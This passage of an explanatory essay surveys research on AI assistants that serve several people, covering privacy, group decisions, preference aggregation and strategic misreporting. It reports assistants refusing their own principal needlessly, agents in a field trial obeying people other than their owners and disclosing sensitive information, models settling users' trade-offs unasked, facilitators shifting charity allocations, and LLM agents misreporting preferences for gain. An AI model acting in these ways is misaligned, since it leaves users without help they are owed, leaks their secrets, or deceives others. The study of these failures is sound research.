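Some refusals came from confusion about who was speaking. Li and Shi wrote a prompt that told the assistant to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger. With this prompt, the assistant wrongly refused its own principal in nine of 12 cases that tested for this confusion. It did so in three of the 12 when a tag on each message identified the reader as the principal or a third party.

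None of the prompts or training methods that Li and Shi tested made both leaks and needless refusals rare, and they argue that the trade-off is structural. Results on Muses-Bench suggest that a model can still do well on both privacy and utility, since GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility, higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on both.

Extra users do not always make secrets less safe. When Yang and colleagues left an attacker alone with the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5's final privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.1. If the main effect of extra users were to add computation, both models should have done better with fewer users. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial outside simulation with twenty researchers, in which agents obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information.

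### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups of people also make bad decisions because members don't share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but the members had to combine their information to identify them. They earned a bonus if all three chose correctly.

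Without help, 32.6% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups helped by a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. The model was not told which candidate was best, and it helped equally whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for the best candidate. The average was 2.3 when the model addressed everyone, so even those groups left most of these ratings unmentioned. Anyone who has collected all 30 ratings can find the best candidate by counting.

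Assistants have a similar weakness. In the meeting task, hidden constraints lowered success by 4 to 17 points in three of four models, even when a single organiser did all the talking. The members of Córdova and colleagues' groups shared a goal, so they had no reason to hide anything. But an assistant that keeps Ana's hospital appointment confidential may leave Ben without a relevant fact, however well it asks questions.

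### Choosing a rule without being asked

Suppose Ana and Ben rate two films out of ten. Ana gives the first film 10 and Ben gives it 3, while both give the second film 6. Choosing by highest total favors the first film, 13 to 12, while choosing what is best for the less satisfied person favors the second. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models 1,200 cases in which two users had rated five options and these two rules would choose different options. Half the cases used real film ratings.

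When the users did not state who should choose the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a single option 93.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 97.9%. When the users told the models not to settle the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked. The calculation takes only a few additions and comparisons, and on a sample of 250 cases all three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use. When the choice was left open, they differed in how often they favoured each rule, so Ana and Ben's evening could depend on which company's model they used.

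An assistant can also influence a decision that people make themselves. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 of real money among charities. Each group had five minutes to discuss three charities at a time. Language-model facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it seemed inclusive, although it did not make participation more equal. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has stayed neutral.

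The best-known attempt to build an explicit rule into a mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study with 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom. Typically, five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election that gives each person an equal vote. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

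Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time in a comparison without the criticism stage. The mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a bonus for winning. After full sessions with the machine, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

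These groups were looking for a statement they could endorse. That is easier than choosing one dinner for Ana and Ben, because a statement can report a disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground means propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them.

### Lies that pay

Tessler and colleagues warn that their method needs people who contribute in good faith. Gibbard's theorem implies that some participants could gain by misreporting their rankings, but no law or budget depended on the result. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 after the criticism stage. If a real decision were at stake, participants who had noticed this might also exaggerate their criticisms.

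In small games, language models can already find lies that benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with the Boston mechanism, which school districts have used to assign places. Each school first admits pupils who ranked it first, so a pupil who honestly puts a popular school first may lose a place at their second choice that they could have had by ranking it first. When agents knew everyone's preferences and the number of places, some frequently misreported their own preferences and were likely to do at least as well as if they had been honest. Under a more complicated rule, their lies often left them worse off.

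Deferred acceptance, a standard alternative to the Boston mechanism, can prevent such lies. It keeps each admission provisional until the end, so honesty is always best for the pupils.

### Shared assistants in use

Anthropic launched a shared assistant for the workplace messaging service Slack in June 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that takes requests from everyone there and remembers earlier work. An assistant for one person can use that person's permissions, but in a shared channel it is unclear whose should apply. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Anthropic avoids this problem by giving Claude its own accounts, with permissions that an administrator sets for each channel. As a result, someone who cannot open a code repository may be able to get Claude to read it for them. Administrators can prevent this by limiting Claude's access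 in each channel to what the channel's least privileged member may see.

Under this approach, access depends on a fixed rule rather than on the language model's decisions, much as Ana and Ben might each have the car on fixed evenings. The rule does not determine which request Claude should carry out when two colleagues' requests conflict.

OpenAI tried a version for friends and families. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that let people add up to 20 users to a chat. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the assistant did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats, which protected secrets but also kept it from using preferences it had already learned. OpenAI began phasing out the feature in July 2026. It said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it was simplifying the product, so the closure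 is not evidence that the assistant handled groups badly. Neither company appears to have published figures on how its shared assistant handles conflicting requests.

### Whether computation is the bottleneck

The table sorts the failures by what it would take to avoid them.

| Failure | What avoiding it takes in these tests | When the hardness proofs would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: confusing who is speaking or who has authority | Reading a label | Never |
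| Disclosure: revealing a secret, or withholding something from a person entitled to it | Checking a name against a list | Never, unless the assistant must also plan around the secret |
| Missing information: deciding before the relevant facts are known | Asking, then checking a small number of options | When private news keeps arriving and people cannot pool it |
| Arbitration: settling a conflict by the wrong rule, or by one that nobody chose | Following the stated rule, or asking for one | When the outcome that the rule favours is hard to find |
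| Strategic behaviour: letting people gain by misreporting | Using a rule under which lies do not pay | When no such rule is good enough and the designer must predict equilibrium play |

Most of the measured failures are in the first four rows, where the tasks needed very little computation. Better labels made one assistant more reliable, and a single organiser made scheduling much easier under the same constraints. Neither change involved solving a harder game. Computing equilibria was therefore not the bottleneck for the assistants in these tests, and a faster equilibrium solver would not have stopped Llama-3-70B from ignoring Rupert.

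A pessimist can reply that the tests are too small and too cooperative to reach the hard problems. Muses-Bench supplies the priorities, Córdova and colleagues' groups share a bonus, and Du's users report their ratings honestly. None of these experiments follows people who compete for the same things for months and learn how to influence the assistant. Simple mistakes may also be hiding strategic failures, because users don't need a clever lie to exploit an assistant that can be persuaded to reveal a secret. As models make fewer simple mistakes, strategy could cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

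This reply is right about what the tests leave out, but it does not show that computation will be the next obstacle. The Boston mechanism has a well-known replacement that is easy to compute, and Du's models needed only an instruction to ask.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some assistants an exact solver. Ana and Ben's car calendar would suit this, because a planner can solve it exactly if the assistant posts both lists. Pairs of real people could share something valuable for several weeks, each with private reasons for wanting it. Some pairs would use an ordinary language-model assistant, some the same assistant with the solver's recommendations, and some a simple rule such as taking turns. If the solver neither improved welfare nor reduced profitable lying even here, the assistant's problem would not be an inability to compute equilibria. If it helped, researchers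 could add people and errands until exact solutions took too long to compute, and measure how much worse the assistant did without them.
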